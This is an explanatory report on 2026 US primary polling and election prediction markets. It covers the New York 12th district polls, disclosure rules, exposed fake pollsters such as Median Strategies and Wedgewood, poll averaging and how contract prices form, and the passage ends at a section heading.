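PIX11, a New York television station, used a simpler rule in 2026 for the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, which had eight candidates on the ballot. The station paid for Emerson's May poll and invited its top four to a debate on 4 June, according to Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026). George Conway was fourth with about 10%. Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher, was fifth with 3% and was not invited.

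Sampling error is a poor argument against that decision. The 7-point gap between Conway and Schwalbe had a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so a second poll the same weekend would almost certainly have shown them in the same order. The same four guests would have qualified under any cut-off between 4% and 9%.

The better objection is that a poll measures current support, and a debate is one way voters find out who the candidates are. In March, 76% of the likely voters in Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) had no opinion of Schwalbe or didn't know her name. She did take part in the second televised debate, on 9 June, and Hell Gate's *Winners and Losers of Last Night's NY-12 Debate* named her its biggest winner. Two weeks later she finished fourth with 7.2% of the vote, ahead of Conway with 6.1%.

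Schwalbe's press aide, Chandra Bozelko, argued in West Side Spirit's *Schwalbe Shows High Spirits After NY-12 Primary Loss* (2026) that the second debate had swayed voters and that more mainstream press coverage would have changed things further. The polls discussed here cannot test those claims, because the last of them ended before either debate. Schwalbe finished more than 30 points behind the winner, so it is hard to believe that the first debate kept her from winning the nomination. But she received 7,819 votes, well above the 4,303-vote margin between the top two, so the decision about whom to invite could have affected which of them won.

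### The polls of New York's 12th district

The seat was open because Jerry Nadler was retiring. Talking Points Memo's *A Very Blue, Very Rich District in New York* (2026) described four front-runners: Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman who had worked for Nadler; Alex Bores, another assemblyman, known for legislation to regulate AI; Jack Schlossberg, a social media commentator and grandson of John F. Kennedy; and Conway, a lawyer and former Republican. Unlike the city's mayoral primary, this one did not use ranked-choice voting, so the candidate with the most votes won.

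At least eleven polls became public. PIX11 sponsored Emerson's, and AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, had the Siena Research Institute interview Democrats aged 50 and over. Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*, a news summary, attributes a late-February poll to a group called Dream NYC. The poll's dates and results match those in Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), which names no sponsor. Hart's March questionnaire and GQR's memo, *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), don't name a sponsor either, though the memo's title leaves little doubt that it was meant to help Conway.

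| Poll | Dates (2026) | Interviews | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | 4–9 Feb | 300 | 8% | 9% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Schoen Cooperman | 22–25 Feb | 300 | 6% | 11% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| GQR | 25 Feb–2 Mar | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Public Policy Polling | 26–27 Feb | 608 | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| Hart Research Associates | 9–13 Mar | 404 | 14% | 19% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
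| Honan Strategy Group | 16–22 Apr | 300 | 28% | 19% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Hart | 6–9 May | 400 | 20% | 21% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| Tavern Research | 11–15 May | 910 | 16% | 20% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| GQR | 12–14 May | 500 | 23% | 26% | 14% | 17% | up to 20% |
| Emerson College Polling | 16–17 May | 425 | 22% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| AARP, ages 50 and over | 27 May–1 Jun | 416 | 32% | 21% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
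| **Result** | 23 Jun | 107,890 votes | 38.9% | 34.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | – |

Schlossberg's leads in February were among the clearest in the whole series. GQR had him 9 points ahead of Conway, with a margin of error of 5.6 points on that lead, and the second Schoen Cooperman poll had him ahead by 10, with a margin of 6.7. He finished third in the primary four months later. A lead larger than its margin of error is evidence about where the race stood in the week of the poll.

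GQR and Public Policy Polling surveyed voters at the same time, but Schlossberg led Bores by 14 points in GQR's poll and trailed him by 2 in the other. That is a difference of 16 points. With samples of those sizes, chance alone should rarely produce a difference of more than 7 points, or about 9 with a design effect of 1.5, so the pollsters must have reached different kinds of voters or asked them differently. GQR called mobile phones and landlines, while Public Policy Polling collected two-thirds of its answers by text. The second Schoen Cooperman poll, which ended the day GQR's began, had Schlossberg ahead of Bores by 12 points. That made GQR's result seem more likely to be right, but polls can share an error, and Schlossberg's lead in Hart's poll two weeks later was only 3 points.

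The Public Policy Polling survey had three candidates within 2 points of each other. Based on that survey alone, and allowing for sampling error, the chance that Bores was truly first was a little under 60%. The voting question also named only four candidates, so the survey could not measure support for the other four, who later received about 9% of the vote.

Hart's March poll is close to the invented race, with 404 interviews and a 3-point lead for Schlossberg over Bores. The formula gives about an 83% chance that he was truly ahead. Hart also reported the results among voters who were familiar with all four main candidates. In that group, Bores had 38%, Lasher 24%, Schlossberg 16% and Conway 10%. Bores's 22-point lead over Schlossberg would have exceeded its margin of error even in a group of 40, although a reader might reasonably have discounted the result because the subgroup was small.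 Hart did not give its size, but it cannot have included many more than 170 people, since 57% of the full sample had no opinion of Lasher.

The most useful figure in the early polls was the result among voters who already knew four candidates. It suggested that Schlossberg's lead came largely from his famous name and would shrink as voters learned about the others. But voters who know that many candidates in March are not typical, and the figure put the eventual winner behind the other assemblyman.

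Four pollsters surveyed the race between 6 and 17 May. Bores led Lasher by 1 point in Hart's poll, by 4 in Tavern's and by 3 in GQR's, and then Emerson put Lasher ahead by 2. Jewish Insider (2026) contrasted Emerson's result with the recent polls that had Bores narrowly ahead. Chance is enough to explain this disagreement, unlike the one in February, because two such polls can easily differ by roughly 8 points and the widest gap here, between Tavern and Emerson, was 6.

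City & State (2026) reported that Lasher was "narrowly leading" in Emerson's poll, which was true of the 425 people interviewed. Without counting the three other polls, the chance that he was ahead of Bores among all likely voters was about 74%, or 70% with a design effect of 1.5. Emerson would have needed about 4,000 interviews for a 2-point lead to exceed its margin of error. Lasher's lead in the poll was within 2 points of the result, but the margin of error on that lead was 6 points, so the accuracy was partly luck.

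Emerson also found 32% of voters undecided, while Lasher led by only 2 points. Between that poll and the count, Lasher gained 17 points and Bores 15, so the undecided voters seem to have split almost evenly between them. If they had split 60–40 for Bores, he would have won.

The polls were better at showing which voters supported each candidate. In Emerson's sample, men preferred Bores to Lasher by 27% to 19%, and women preferred Lasher by 24% to 15%. The overall shares imply that the sample included roughly 175 men and 250 women, so the margins of error on those leads are about 10 and 8 points. This split would be weak evidence on its own, but Public Policy Polling had found nearly the same pattern in February, with Bores ahead by 11 points among men and Lasher by 8 among women. Two separate samples are unlikely to produce such similar splits by chance.

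The same February survey shows how unreliable subgroup figures can be. Among voters with no more than a high school education, it put Schlossberg at 39% and Bores at zero, but this group made up 4% of the sample, or about 24 people. The margin of error on Schlossberg's share is about 20 percentage points. If Bores's true support in the group had been 12%, a sample that small would still have included none of his supporters about one time in twenty.

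In June, AARP's poll gave Lasher an 11-point lead over Bores among Democrats aged 50 and over, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The lead was clear only for that age group, and PoliticsNY's *NY-12* (2026) correctly reported it as a lead among older voters.

A reader could have used the earlier polls to take it further. In Hart's March sample, 62% of likely voters were 50 or older. If that share was right, Bores needed to lead by about 18 points among younger voters to tie. In February Public Policy Polling had found him only 9 points ahead among voters aged 18 to 45, and Emerson College Polling reported in May that both men had support across the age groups. Weighting the AARP and Public Policy Polling leads by the size of each group gives Lasher an overall lead of about 3 points, and he won by 4. That is closer than the method could be expected to get, because it combines polls taken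 three months apart, with age groups that don't quite match, and sampling error alone gives the estimate a margin of about 6 points.

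## How primary polls are released, checked and averaged

A primary poll reaches the public only if somebody pays for it and then decides to publish it. Organisations with no stake in the result often can't afford one. Scott Huffmon, who directs South Carolina's Winthrop Poll, has given up live phone interviews. "We just can't afford it," The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him as saying. Campaigns and their allies pay for many of the polls that remain. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) point out in the Associated Press report *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* that this can leave a midterm primary with few or no reliable, independent polls.

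New firms fill part of the gap, since anyone can now send a survey link by text message. According to The Spokesman-Review, two high school juniors in Pennsylvania founded Patriot Polling in 2022, and 538 soon listed their surveys. Strength In Numbers (2026), Morris's newsletter, says AI tools make it trivial to produce the paperwork and result tables for a survey that never took place.

Campaigns publish polls to influence donors and rivals. Governor Janet Mills of Maine suspended her 2026 Senate campaign weeks before the primary, after low poll numbers left her short of money. Mandela Barnes left Wisconsin's race for governor two weeks before the vote, saying it was clear who the nominee would be. He meant Francesca Hong, who was leading the polls but narrowly lost to David Crowley.

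### How sound polls can mislead together

Suppose that in the eight-candidate race Fox truly leads Grant by 3 points. Grant's campaign runs three sound polls of 400 voters each, publishes any that show him ahead and keeps the others private. The standard error on the lead is 3.35 points, so each poll has an 18.5% chance of putting Grant in front. The chance that at least one of the three does so is

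1 − 0.815³ ≈ 0.46.

The polls Grant publishes under this rule will show him ahead by nearly 2 points on average. That differs from his true margin by almost 5 points, even though nobody has falsified anything.

If Fox's campaign follows the same rule, its published polls will show her ahead by about 4 points, 1 point more than her true lead. Selective release thus overstates the standing of a trailing candidate much more than that of a leading one. If the two campaigns poll equally often, their published polls together average to the true 3-point lead, because Fox's campaign publishes every poll that shows her ahead and her rival's publishes every poll that shows her behind. Primaries rarely have that balance, since some candidates can't afford a poll and a front-runner may see no reason to publish hers.

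Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter, adjusts partisan polls in its averages of the national vote for Congress and in its election forecasts. It assumes that such a poll overstates its sponsor's margin by about 1.7 points, until the polling firm's own record shows otherwise. The same adjustment would remove about a third of the distortion in Grant's published polls.

### What a pollster should disclose

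AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) asks pollsters to publish twelve things along with their results:

1. the type of research, such as a survey or a focus group
2. who conducted it, who sponsored it and where the money came from
3. the exact wording of the questions and anything shown before them
4. the population it covers, such as likely voters, and the rule that defines it
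5. how the pollster found the respondents, including the supplier of any list or panel
6. how the interviews took place and in which languages
7. the dates
8. the number of interviews and the precision of the results, including whether the margin of error allows for the design effect
9. how the pollster weighted the answers, and where the targets came from
10. checks on data quality, such as screening for bots
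11. a general statement of the survey's limits
12. any use of AI in collecting or processing the data

Pollsters should also give further details within 30 days to anyone who asks, including the number of respondents in each subgroup and the records needed to calculate a response rate. Hart and GQR did not say who sponsored their polls of New York's 12th district, though they should have.

The item on AI was added in the June 2026 revision. Under the same revision, researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". In a summary written before its members voted on the changes, AAPOR (2026) said it would stop reviewing the code on a fixed five-year cycle because AI was changing the field too quickly.

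The code is a limited guide to quality. AAPOR says that it does not certify anyone's competence. Kathleen Weldon of the Roper Center, an archive of opinion surveys, told The Journalist's Resource that bad polls can be transparent but that "it is very uncommon for good polls to not be transparent." The code also doesn't prevent selective release, because it doesn't require campaigns to publish polls they would rather keep private.

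### Who gets into the averages

Aggregators, the sites that collect and average polls, enforce disclosure more effectively than AAPOR can, because they can leave a poll out. The New York Times requires basic information about how a poll was conducted and who is behind it. Its editors also ask pollsters directly who they are, how they drew their samples and who funds them.

The polling site FiftyPlusOne (50+1) publishes its standards, which are partly based on AAPOR's code. A pollster must have some method of making the sample representative, label any poll done for a campaign or party, answer questions about its methods and never falsify data. The pollster doesn't have to be accurate, because the site's models can adjust for a poor record. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) also rules out surveys with AI-generated respondents. Generating 50,000 of these respondents instead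 of 500 produces more output from the same model but no more information about the public.

Decision Desk HQ's *Polling Methodology* sets similar conditions for the company's averages and requires polling firms to name their principal members publicly. Silver Bulletin tries to include every professional survey, but it leaves out polls from firms it suspects of faking data, as well as polls that give voters leading information about the candidates before asking whom they support.

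These rules can affect bets as well as averages. Kalshi has listed a contract on who will lead the next poll of a race, which it settles using The New York Times's table of polls. The contract counts only polls listed under "Select pollsters", not those that appear only under "All polls".

### Median Strategies

In early August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies announced on social media: "Polling has a credibility problem. Ours is the fix." It then published three fabricated polls.

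| Contest | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin, Democratic primary for governor | Hong ahead of Crowley by 23 points |
| Nevada, general election for governor | Joe Lombardo, the governor, ahead by 5 |
| Los Angeles, runoff for mayor | Karen Bass, the mayor, ahead of Nithya Raman by nearly 12 |

The Los Angeles poll spread furthest. Median claimed to have questioned 560 voters from 30 July to 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, according to *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results* (2026). That margin is correct for 560 interviews, so a reader who checked it would have found nothing wrong. Other details looked odder. The three-page document had only one sentence on methods, as NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'* noted. It also showed Bass, a Democrat with low approval ratings, winning 85% of first-round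 supporters of the Republican Spencer Pratt.

Bass cited the poll on social media as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". The California Post ran a story on it, and it also fooled several local television and radio stations, according to Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026). Social media accounts that repost polls spread Median's numbers too.

The New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne never listed Median's polls. Will Davis, who directs election data at the Times, told the Associated Press that the release lacked basic information about how the firm had conducted the poll and who was behind it. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne noticed that the Wisconsin document did not name the source of its voter file or the vendor that had supposedly collected part of the sample. The Times and FiftyPlusOne both sent Median questions and got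 no reply.

Noah Goldberg, a reporter at the Los Angeles Times, also kept asking, and on Monday 17 August Median told the newspaper that the results were fake and replaced its website with a notice describing a "short-term social experiment". Bass deleted her post. The Guardian's *Website behind widely shared fake election polls run by 21-year-old* (2026) then identified the man behind the site as Rahil Prakash, who said he had wanted to see whether fake polls could spread that easily.

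Peoples and colleagues found visible price movement in only one of the three contests, with none in Wisconsin or Nevada. They report that Kalshi's contract on Bass rose from about 63 to about 65 cents within fifteen minutes of Median's post. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post. Until then the race had been a *thin market*, one with so little trading that a small order can move the price. A typical trade that week had been under $10.

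David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, followed the Bass contracts for longer. On Kalshi, the price peaked at 67.2 cents and fell after the exposure. On Polymarket, it rose from 61 cents the day before the release to 70 on the morning of 17 August. Other news may explain part of the four-day rise, but the fall on Kalshi suggests that some traders had believed the poll.

Kalshi drew the opposite lesson. In Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, its spokesman, Jack Such, called election markets "a filter for misinformation" and said they had barely reacted. The 2-cent rise in Los Angeles gives his claim some support. The lack of movement in Wisconsin adds very little, because genuine polls already had Hong ahead by double digits and traders rated Crowley a long shot, so someone who believed the fake poll would have had little reason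 to trade on it.

People immediately suspected that Median had published the polls to profit from the markets. Prakash denied placing any bets on the three races. Sources familiar with the exchanges' checks told NPR that Kalshi had found no such bets in his account and that he did not appear to have an account at Polymarket. This is good evidence that he didn't bet, but not proof, because Polymarket's offshore exchange lets people trade anonymously.

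AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication and urged journalists to be careful, especially when results are "novel or unexpected". That advice would have helped in Los Angeles, but the fake poll in Wisconsin agreed with what most people already believed. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes it as reinforcing the consensus that Hong was the favourite.

### A fake pollster that answered the questions

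Radcliffe admitted in August that Median might have got past her with plausible answers. "This is an industry built on trust," she told the Associated Press. Two months later, it emerged that another firm, Wedgewood Polls, had got past The New York Times in this way. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the newspaper cited around 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October. Wedgewood had answered the newspaper's questions about its pollsters' identities, its sampling and its funding. On 20 October, after an inquiry from FiftyPlusOne, the firm admitted to inventing its data and, like Median, said it had been running an experiment.

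Roth Smith (2026) says in *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* that Wedgewood claimed to survey primaries as well as general elections, and that Decision Desk HQ and Silver Bulletin included its numbers in their averages. The entry rules caught a fake pollster that ignored questions but initially missed one that lied in its answers. An aggregator could also ask for the anonymised answers of individual respondents or an invoice from the company that sent the text messages. A fake pollster could forge these too, but that would take more work.

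### The Florida pollster that changed its respondents' answers

The Public Sentiment Institute (TPSI) altered some respondents' answers in its polling of Florida's 2026 Republican primary for governor, in which James Fishback and Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor, were both well behind Byron Donalds. After the vote, the firm published an account of why its polls had greatly overstated Fishback's support. It said it had expected too many young voters, which is an ordinary misjudgement. It also said that Collins had been "polling in the twenties", which "did not align with our read of the race", so it had picked out Collins supporters who resembled Fishback's voters in other respects and counted them for Fishback.

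Weighting would not have changed those answers. This also differs from asking undecided voters which way they lean, because these people had already named a candidate.

FiftyPlusOne had been investigating the firm before this admission. Following a tip, it found in public spending records that Fishback's campaign had paid TPSI $1,575 on 9 June for polling. TPSI released a survey of the race the next day and another on 30 June, neither naming a sponsor. When it released a third on 13 August, it said no campaign had paid for it. The records don't prove that the campaign asked for better numbers, and the August statement may be true of that survey alone. But readers of the June polls were not told that one of the candidates was a client.

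The result TPSI had distrusted was about right, as Collins finished in the mid-twenties and Fishback got 10%. The firm's doubts are understandable, because Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 Republican Primary Election Voters* (2026), a July poll of 500 voters, had put Collins at 11% and Fishback at 12%, with 31% undecided. But by moving its figures closer to what it expected, TPSI discarded the most useful finding from its interviews.

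FiftyPlusOne banned TPSI permanently and removed its polls. Decision Desk HQ keeps them on file but excludes them from its averages. FiftyPlusOne also suspended Patriot Polling, whose chief executive had received $1,500 from Fishback's campaign twelve days before the firm released a favourable survey with no named sponsor. Patriot Polling did not answer FiftyPlusOne's questions.

### What an average can fix

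Averaging shrinks sampling error but leaves the error that all polls of a race share. With *k* polls in the average, the variance of the sampling error falls to one *k*th of a single poll's, so

total error = √( shared² + sampling² / *k* ).

A poll of 400 in a crowded field has a sampling error of about 3.4 points on the lead, and we assume a shared error of 5 points.

| Polls in the average | Total error, shared error of 5 points | Total error, no shared error |
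|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 0 |

Averaging four polls removes less than a point of error, and averaging any number of polls could remove only one point in total. If Fox leads by an average of 3 points in four polls, her chance of being ahead would be 96% if sampling error were the only error, but it is a little over 70% once the error the polls share is included.

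For many primaries, a shared error of 5 points is too low an estimate. The 13-point average miss that 50+1 found in Senate and governor primaries suggests a shared error nearer 15. Part of that error comes from voters who decided or switched after the last interviews, and averaging polls can't remove that part either. With a shared error of 15 points, the total error is 15.4 points for one poll and 15.1 for an average of four.

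The last eight public polls of Michigan's Senate primary all overstated El-Sayed's lead. If each poll had been equally likely to miss in either direction, all eight would have missed in the same direction less than 1% of the time. A pollster who adjusts results to fit expectations, as TPSI did, makes this problem worse, because other pollsters may share those expectations.

Most aggregators weight the polls instead of taking a simple average, though Silver Bulletin finds that sample size matters less in practice than in theory. Silver Bulletin also corrects for *house effects*, the persistent differences between one firm's polls and other firms' polls. If a firm's results run 3 points more Democratic than other polls taken at the same time, Silver Bulletin subtracts part of that difference. It subtracts only a small fraction if the firm has polled the race only once or twice, as is common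 in a primary. The correction moves a firm's results closer to those of other pollsters, so it doesn't remove an error that they all share.

Poll averagers can also limit how much one campaign influences an average. Suppose two independent polls have Fox ahead by 3 points and Grant's campaign publishes three internal polls with Grant ahead by 2. A simple average of the five shows a tie. Decision Desk HQ combines all of a candidate's internal polls into one entry, which would put Fox ahead by 1.3 points, still less than half her lead in the independent polls. A fake poll also distorts an average more when there are few other polls in it. One that is 20 points off moves the lead by 5 points in an average of four polls, but by 1 point in an average of twenty.

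The hardest choice in averaging primary polls is how quickly to discard old ones. A short window leaves few polls to average, and a long one includes opinions that voters no longer hold. Decision Desk HQ gives older polls more weight when a race has few polls, which adds some bias but makes the average steadier. It found no sign that early polls of US House races were less accurate than later ones, but New York's 12th district was an exception. A simple average of the ten polls there that covered voters of all ages puts Schlossberg first with 19%, ahead of Bores at 18% and Lasher at 17%, but Schlossberg finished a distant third. The average of the four polls from May put Bores ahead of Lasher by 1.5 points. Lasher won by 4, so that average missed by 5.5 points, about what the formula gives for four polls with a shared error of 5 points.

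## How trading sets a price and who can move it

Traders set a market price by accepting or ignoring each other's orders, whereas an aggregator combines polls with a formula. Anyone with an account and some money can place an order.

### From orders to a displayed figure

Suppose an exchange lists five contracts on the nomination in the eight-candidate race: one each for Fox, Grant, Hale and Ivey, and one that pays if anybody else wins. A trader who wants Fox's contract can place a *bid*, an order to buy a certain number at a certain price. A trader who wants to sell places an *offer*. If a new order matches one that is already waiting, the two trade at once. If not, it joins the *order book*, the list of orders still waiting for a partner. Fox's book might look like this:

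| Order | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 56 cents | 300 |
| Offer | 54 cents | 100 |
| Bid | 50 cents | 120 |
| Bid | 49 cents | 400 |

The gap between the best bid and the best offer, here 4 cents, is the *spread*. A trader who buys immediately pays 54 cents, and one who sells immediately gets 50. Selling a contract without owning it amounts to buying "No".

When the highest bid is 50 cents and the lowest offer is 54, a website that shows a single number may use the midpoint, 52 cents, or the price of the last trade. That trade could have happened a minute ago at 54 cents or last week at 47. Both numbers are easy to shift when few people are trading. Buying one contract at 54 cents makes 54 the last price. Bidding 53 cents for one contract raises the midpoint to 53.5 without a trade.

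A large order moves the price by using up the orders closest to the current price. Suppose someone buys 400 Fox contracts, paying 54 cents each for the first 100 and 56 cents each for the other 300. If that uses up both offers and the next seller wants 61 cents, the best offer is now 61. In a busy market, other sellers would soon offer contracts at 55 or 56 cents, but in a thinly traded one the gap may last for days.

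### Prices that add up to 110

Each of the five contracts has its own order book, so the displayed prices need not sum to 100, even though exactly one contract will pay.

| Contract | Best bid | Best offer | Midpoint | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 50 | 54 | 52 | 47.3% |
| Grant | 28 | 32 | 30 | 27.3% |
| Hale | 11 | 17 | 14 | 12.7% |
| Ivey | 6 | 12 | 9 | 8.2% |
| Anyone else | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4.5% |
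| **Total** | 98 | 122 | 110 | 100% |

The midpoints sum to 110 cents, but nobody can profit from the excess. A trader who sold one of each contract would collect the five bids, which total 98 cents, and owe a dollar to the holder of the winning contract.

If the bids summed to 104, selling all five contracts would guarantee a profit of 4 cents, and traders look for such chances. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined nearly 300,000 trades on the 2012 presidential election at Intrade, an Irish exchange that has since closed. The busiest trader there repeatedly sold all 22 contracts almost simultaneously and made $61,871 without ever having more than $9,877 at risk. This was possible because Intrade required only a deposit that covered the worst possible loss. On an exchange that requires full payment for every "No" contract, the five-contract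 trade would tie up $3.96 to earn 4 cents.

Analysts often rescale prices by dividing each by the total, as in the last column. This assumes that every price is too high by the same proportion, so it takes almost 5 points from Fox and half a point from "anyone else". If every price were instead too high by 2 cents, Fox's chance would be 50%. If the whole excess were in the three cheapest contracts, Fox's chance would be 52%. Fox's estimated chance therefore varies by 5 points depending on the method, and analysts can't tell from the prices alone which method is right.

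Rescaling also works only if the list is complete and only one contract pays out. In California's top-two primary, prices for advancing to the general election should sum to 200, so rescaling them to 100 would halve every candidate's estimated chance.

### Why long shots cost too much

The prices of cheap contracts are suspect because of *long-shot bias*, the tendency of unlikely outcomes to trade above their true chance. Bettors have shown this bias at racetracks for over a century. Wlezien, the political scientist, told Undark that he had documented it in American election markets in a 2008 paper. Casual bettors like a small chance of a big payout and will overpay for it.

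Other traders could correct this by betting against the long shots, but they would earn little by doing so. Suppose a candidate with a 1% chance trades at 5 cents. A "No" contract costs 95 cents and pays 99 on average, a gain of 4 cents. If the primary is a year away, 95 cents in a savings account at 4% interest earns 3.8 cents with no risk. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, the bet earns an average of only 0.2 cents more than the savings account.

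Fees can turn that small gain into a loss. Motta and Ralston (2026) explain in *Coming to an election near you* that prediction-market platforms don't bet against their customers, so they make their money by charging for each trade. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) blame PredictIt's fees and its cap on stakes for keeping near-certain contracts below a dollar in 2020, even though traders could see they were underpriced.

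The bias adds up in a crowded primary. Six hopeless candidates at 2 cents each account for 12 cents of the total, and proportional rescaling would take most of that from the favourite's price.

### When a price equals the average belief

A price of 60 cents means that traders, on average, put the chance at 60%, but only under certain conditions. Economists have argued about how much the exceptions matter.

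Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who each stake a fixed budget on whichever side looks cheap to them. Call the price *m*, in dollars, and let *s* be the share of all the money that belongs to people who think the chance is higher than *m*. For each dollar in the market, they buy *s*/*m* "Yes" contracts, and everyone else buys (1 − *s*)/(1 − *m*) "No" contracts. Each "Yes" needs a matching "No", so the two quantities must be equal, and that happens only when

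*s* = *m*.

A price of 60 cents therefore means that 60% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 60%, whether they put it at 61% or are certain of victory. If they are certain and everyone else puts the chance just under 60%, the average belief is 84%. If they put it just over 60% and everyone else thinks the candidate has no chance, the average is 36%. In general, at a price of *m* dollars, the average belief can be anything between *m*² and 2*m* − *m*².

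The same model can produce long-shot bias. Suppose traders' estimates of Ivey's chance are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, averaging 10%. Her price settles at 16.7 cents, where a dollar buys six "Yes" contracts but only 1.2 "No" contracts. At that price, the one-sixth of the money held by traders who put her chance above 16.7% buys as many contracts as the other five-sixths.

Real traders seldom stake everything on a small disagreement. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which they bet more the further the price is from their own estimate. Under one standard form of caution, known as logarithmic utility, a trader with wealth *y* who puts the chance at *q* buys

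*y*(*q* − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

contracts, and a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales cancel out only when *m* is the average of all the beliefs, weighted by wealth. With most other degrees of caution, the price stayed within about a percentage point of the average as long as beliefs spanned no more than ten points. The gap grew when traders disagreed more and when the price was close to 0 or 100. Very cautious traders even produced the opposite of long-shot bias.

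Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried their model on the 2004 presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of Americans expected him to win. The average belief consistent with both figures was close to 55% under every set of assumptions they tested. This result assumes that traders held the same range of beliefs as the public. The model also predicts the smallest gap between price and average belief when the price is near 50 cents. Most candidates in a crowded primary are priced far below that, and traders can disagree more when they have few polls to go on.

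A different answer to Manski is that the average belief doesn't matter. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called his paper "something of a red herring" because supporters of the markets claim only that prices predict well. That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why prices should predict well if many traders are biased or badly informed.

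### The marginal trader

One explanation is the *marginal-trader hypothesis*. Most traders may be biased, but a few active, unbiased ones set the price by buying when a contract is too cheap and selling when it is too expensive. Robert Forsythe and his colleagues proposed this in 1992 to explain how the Iowa Electronic Markets had produced accurate prices with a narrow group of participants.

Crane and Strumpf tested the idea on trading in Kalshi's election contracts from 4 October to 5 November 2024, using anonymised records from the company. They grouped accounts by how often each one traded.

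| Trades per account | Share of accounts | Share of volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

One account in 500 did nearly four-fifths of the trading, and only that group made money. Traders from more Republican areas were more likely to back Republicans if they had made ten or fewer trades, but not if they had made over 100. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the profits are the weaker evidence because nearly all of this trading concerned a single election day. In the main presidential contracts, the busiest traders had put 64% of their money on Donald Trump. He won, so someone who favoured him for bad reasons would have profited too.

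But the trader at the margin can be the most biased one in the market. Rothschild and Sethi found that 87% of traders on Intrade in 2012 never switched sides between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Leaving aside those who only exploited gaps between prices, traders without a strong lean accounted for just 15% of the volume. Most people who sold Romney contracts sold to one very large buyer, who was far from neutral.

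The hypothesis therefore holds only if unbiased traders have enough money to outweigh everyone else. A cap on stakes can prevent that. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, and the bets reflected party loyalty. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their presidential shares on Trump, and registered Democrats placed 36% of theirs on him. The possible profit also has to be worth the effort after fees. Finally, somebody has to know that the price is wrong, which is hard in a primary where the polling average may miss by 13 points.

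### Where the money is in 2026

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group critical of election betting, counted the bets on congressional races at Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket's American site up to 10 August 2026. Its briefing *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) puts the total at $133 million, compared with $92 million for the entire 2024 cycle. Those figures cover primaries and general elections. Bettors had staked at least one dollar on 460 of the 470 seats.

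Most of the money was bet on a few races. The Senate races in Texas, Maine and Michigan and the contest for Kentucky's 4th district drew tens of millions of dollars. The Kentucky seat is safely Republican, so traders were presumably betting mainly on the primary. On Kalshi, 50 seats accounted for 95% of the volume.

On Polymarket, 87% of the congressional markets had drawn less than $10,000, and 80% had involved 100 or fewer wallets, the accounts that hold a trader's cryptocurrency. The Collective also found that spending $100 would have moved the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of the markets under $10,000 that had open orders.

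Even a statewide primary can attract little money. A week before Connecticut voted in August, traders had staked just over $100,000 on all its primaries combined (Ingram, 2026, *More than $100,000 in bets placed on CT's primary elections*). More than half was on the contest between Governor Ned Lamont and his Democratic challenger, Josh Elliott. By comparison, Kalshi's two main presidential contracts in 2024 drew $168 million in a month.

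A small share of wallets accounts for most of the trading. Among wallets betting on congressional races at Polymarket, the top 1%, about 400 wallets, accounted for 68% of the volume, ten wallets accounted for 17%, and the bottom half accounted for 0.2%. In a much larger set of events, *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the trading. The true concentration could be higher, because one person can own several wallets.

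The marginal-trader hypothesis predicts concentration, so it isn't a bad sign in itself. The ten biggest wallets had bet on 91% of the seats, which suggests professionals or automated programs rather than fans of one candidate. But ten traders spread over more than 400 races can't study each race closely.

Trading volume can also make a market look more informative than it is. Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, told Undark that "wash trading", in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy, appears to be common on Polymarket. Such trades add volume without adding information.

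### Two very large bets

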